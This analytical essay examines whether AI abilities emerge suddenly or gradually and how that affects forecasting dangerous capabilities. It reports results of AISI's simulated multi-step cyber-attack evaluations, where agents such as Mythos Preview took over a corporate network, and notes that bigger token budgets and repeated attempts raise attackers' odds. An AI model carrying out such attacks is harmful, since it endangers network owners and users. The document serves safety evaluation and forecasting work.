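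Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens it uses at each position. Before the jump, two important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the sequence. After it, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

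The researchers then copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, without changing the earlier model's weights. Copying the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects recovered most of the gain. This is stronger evidence than two matching curves, because changing the attention patterns changed the result. It also means the rest of the earlier model could already use those patterns, which fits Barak's idea of hidden progress.

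Someone who believes in gradual progress might also argue that a fast but smooth improvement could fit between two checkpoints, which are 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. Plotting probability can hide early progress too. If the probability of the right token rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss halves, but the probability still looks like zero on a linear scale.

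Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task very close to Barak's parity puzzle. The network had to produce 16 bits, each depending on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in sudden drops, each occurring when the network learned which inputs determined one of the output bits. When the researchers steered its attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once. This suggests that the delay in this task came from finding the relevant inputs. The weights may still have been changing gradually during the plateaus, as they did in Barak and colleagues' networks.

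The type of attention may matter too. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a theory of how networks learn to copy, in which the loss drops discontinuously with softmax attention, the standard kind, but continuously with a simpler linear kind. But attention can't fully explain sudden learning, because Barak and colleagues saw plateaus and sharp drops in networks without it.

Overall loss can fall smoothly despite sudden learning of this kind if different skills arrive at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training. They found frequent breakthroughs on particular groups that did not show up in the average loss. Barak points to the reverse case, in which gradual progress underlies a sudden jump.

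Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their models all have under a billion parameters and that they tested elementary skills. We don't know whether a complex ability in a frontier model would also depend on a few attention patterns, or on so many parts that it would improve smoothly overall.

### Smooth changes that remain hard to predict

Gradual change in models would not by itself make their test scores predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that on multiple-choice tests, much of the difficulty of predicting scores comes from the wrong options. They found that for the same probability on the right option, the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude.

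Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them can overtake the right answer. Forecasting the score would therefore require a separate forecast for each wrong option on each question, and they leave open whether that is possible.

The evidence supports Barak's answer of "both", but partly for reasons he doesn't give. The parity and modular addition experiments show that gradual changes can underlie a sudden success, although researchers had to look inside the network to find them. The multiple-choice result supports his claim that abilities can be unpredictable even when the loss is predictable. He also claims that some thresholds are real because a task requires many steps to all succeed, but these experiments mostly don't test that. They suggest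 a mechanism his post doesn't mention, in which a network acquires a necessary component late and quickly, at a time that depends on the random seed.

The coin model can account for this if the coins can have different probabilities. Suppose a model gets each of the first 19 steps of a 20-step task right with probability 0.95, but the last step needs an attention pattern it hasn't learned, so it gets that step right with probability 0.01. It then completes the task 0.4% of the time. If learning the pattern raises the last step's probability to 0.99, the success rate rises to 37%, with no change in the other 19 steps. Another model trained with the same recipe might learn the pattern much later, or not at all.

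## What the argument means for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Barak's argument is relevant to dangerous capabilities, though his post does not discuss them, because developers and governments would like to know what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it, or at least before its release. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a cyber-attack unaided.

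The dispute supports two opposite conclusions. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI in 2023 that artificial general intelligence might have huge consequences for society but that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". If he is right, evaluators with a good enough metric will get a warning. Barak's coin example supports the more worrying conclusion. If a harmful task consists of many steps that must all succeed, several models in a row may fail completely and the next may succeed. If nobody can decompose the task, evaluators will have no partial score to warn them. Which conclusion fits better depends partly on how AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, fail as tasks get longer.

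### How agents fail on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the coin model to work out how long a task a model can manage. With step accuracy p, the number of steps at which a model succeeds half the time is:

50% horizon = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has about the same chance of completing a 693-step task. On a test of single steps, that improvement is less than one percentage point and looks like the end of progress, even though the model can now do tasks ten times longer.

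To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers gave them a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the information they needed and did not need to plan. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

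The steps were not independent. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in a model's record of earlier turns, the lower its accuracy at turn 100. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It did not happen in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The coin model may therefore fit today's reasoning agents better than earlier models, at least on a task where every step is the same easy sum.

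Realistic tasks are messier. METR, a research non-profit, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and timed how long people took to do them. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. This is the coin model with minutes in place of steps. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

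Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change, and for every model the rate fell as the task went on. The curve's parameter k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant, was about 0.6 for AI agents.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Success, constant failure rate | Success, declining rate (k = 0.6) |
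|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% |

A company that wants reliable work from an agent will care most about the top row. The bottom rows matter more for misuse, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only an occasional success. If failure rates do decline, agents will occasionally complete very long harmful tasks much earlier than the coin model implies. Those successes will also be easier to detect in testing, since a success rate of 9% will probably show up within a few dozen attempts, while one of 0.4% may not show up in hundreds.

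The estimates at both ends of the table are uncertain. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. A declining failure rate also doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Ord points out that mixing easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate were constant within each task, because the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be ones that are easy for their length.

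### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network in which an agent, given initial access, must complete a chain of 32 steps to take full control. Completing the whole chain is a hard metric, and the number of steps completed is a soft one. The results below come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

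| Model | Token budget per attempt | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

A later version of Mythos Preview completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

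One can check these figures against Barak's coin example. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failed step. An average of 16 completed steps then implies a step accuracy of about 95.3% and a completion rate of 22%. An average of 22 implies 97.6% and 46%. In this model, roughly halving the error rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, roughly doubles the completion rate.

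The observed completion rates were lower, at 0% and 30%, but ten attempts per model are too few to conclude much from the difference. A model with a true completion rate of 22% would fail all ten attempts about one time in twelve, and a model with a true rate of 46% would complete three or fewer about one time in four. For the same reason, the rise from 3 completions to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck.

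But there is also reason to expect a shortfall, because the steps are not equally hard. The best attempt by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* estimates that those 22 steps would take a human expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole chain, so an agent that has done two thirds of the steps may have done less than half of the work. If the model took the steps in order, the first 22 would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. (AISI's later post estimates 20 hours for the whole chain.)

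Even if the steps are equal, the average number completed doesn't show how often a model finishes the task. A model that averages 16 steps might stop halfway every time, or it might finish half of its attempts and fail at the first step in the others.

The assumption that an attempt ends at the first failure is wrong too, because an agent can try something else until its tokens run out. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens took Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 16. That gain is about three quarters of the improvement from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 at a fixed budget, which was about eight steps over eighteen months. Using the larger budget required no special skill from the operator.

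None of this shows that the models could break into a well-defended company. AISI notes that the simulated network had no active defenders and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Visible progress and missed dates

These results count against Barak's pessimism about decomposition. The first full completion, in April 2026, looks sudden if we count only completions, because every earlier model had failed. But counting steps would have shown progress for a year and a half, and in February the crude coin calculation would have suggested that a full completion was already feasible.

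However, AISI could count the steps because it had built the network and knew a route through it. Barak's claim was about tasks for which nobody has a list of steps, such as a kind of attack that no one has carried out.

Counting steps also did not let anyone predict when a model would finish. A straight line from 1.7 steps to 9.8 over eighteen months would reach 22 steps about 27 months later, but Mythos Preview reached 22 in about two months. Roughly half of the extra steps came from the bigger token budget and half from the better model.

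Progress on AISI's other simulation, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, was more abrupt. The most recent models in February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt completed more than three. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete the simulation. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so an evaluator who tested only the first version would have missed the change.

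AISI has also tried to forecast directly, using time horizons. It estimates how long human experts need for each of many smaller hacking tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend as well.

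Such revisions change how much time people can expect to have to prepare. If a worrying task is 16 times longer than those models can do now, it is four doublings away, which would take 32 months at the first rate and 19 at the second. The February estimate looked solid, since leaving out any single model would have moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next models still exceeded the trend. AISI warns that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

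The test also lacked tasks long enough to show the limit of Mythos Preview's ability. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit on tokens.

Mythos Preview's results on AISI's tests could reflect a real jump in ability, or the tests may have happened to catch the model at a threshold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one scale and found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws.

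The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported far more serious flaws than usual in April and May, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main gains may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

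A newsletter post, *Claude Mythos #3*, combines the two readings, much as Barak's athlete example does. It argues that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". This is plausible, but the explanation depends partly on the increase in size, which a forecaster would also have had to predict. Trends can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general index of capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

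### Compute and loss as guides

Barak framed his prediction problem in terms of training compute, but by the end of 2026 compute had become a poorer guide to what a new model can do. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An outsider who inferred a model's abilities from its estimated compute could misjudge both the amount of compute and how efficiently the developer had used it.

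Loss avoids some of this, since it falls with better methods as well as more compute. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he objects to using loss to set a limit on development, partly because it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code.

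This second stage can matter more than the first. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. A model with lower loss can even be less capable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. These results strengthen Barak's 2023 claim that loss can't be used to tell which tasks a model can solve, for a reason separate from the coin example.

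Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use loss as a shared measure to inform safety standards. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data. But he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), and concedes that today's tests may miss them. This is a clear example of what Barak described, a forecast of the loss without a forecast of the abilities.

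The date when a model will reach a given loss is also uncertain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. Scaling laws relate loss to developers' resources and methods, but do not predict how fast those will improve.

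Developers can also make a model's loss misleading. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, although it could be extremely capable. They still support a limit on loss as one measure among several. Such a limit is easier to defend than using loss to forecast particular dangers.

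### What evaluators can do

If evaluators know the steps of a harmful task, they should report how far each attempt got as well as whether it succeeded. They could also weight each step by how long it takes an expert. On AISI's corporate network, the best attempt before Mythos Preview would then have scored about 43% instead of 69%, which is probably a better guide to how much work remained. It would also help to know where attempts stop, because if most stop at the same step, a single new skill could let the next model get much further, as in the earlier example of a model that lacks one attention pattern.

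Evaluators should also run more attempts than they usually do. Ten failures in a row do not rule out a true success rate of 25%, while a hundred would lower the upper limit to about 3%. Running a hundred attempts is expensive when each one uses 100 million tokens, so evaluators may have to reserve this for models that already complete most of the steps.

The token budget needs the same care, since a low one can make a model look harmless. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found no plateau in performance up to 100 million tokens. A developer could test at several budgets, plot the results and ask what an attacker with more money could achieve. AISI keeps the limit low in its time-horizon tests to compare models over time. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

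These tests cover only tasks that somebody has thought of, and capabilities have arrived earlier than the tests forecast, so developers need a safety margin. Precautions should start when a model can do part of a dangerous task, before it can finish. On AISI's corporate network, waiting until a model could complete half of the steps would have been too late, because Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps and a model that could complete the chain followed only about two months later. Mythos Preview may have been as much as 13 months ahead of the trend, so a developer that relies on a trend line would do well to have its safeguards ready a year before the date the line gives.
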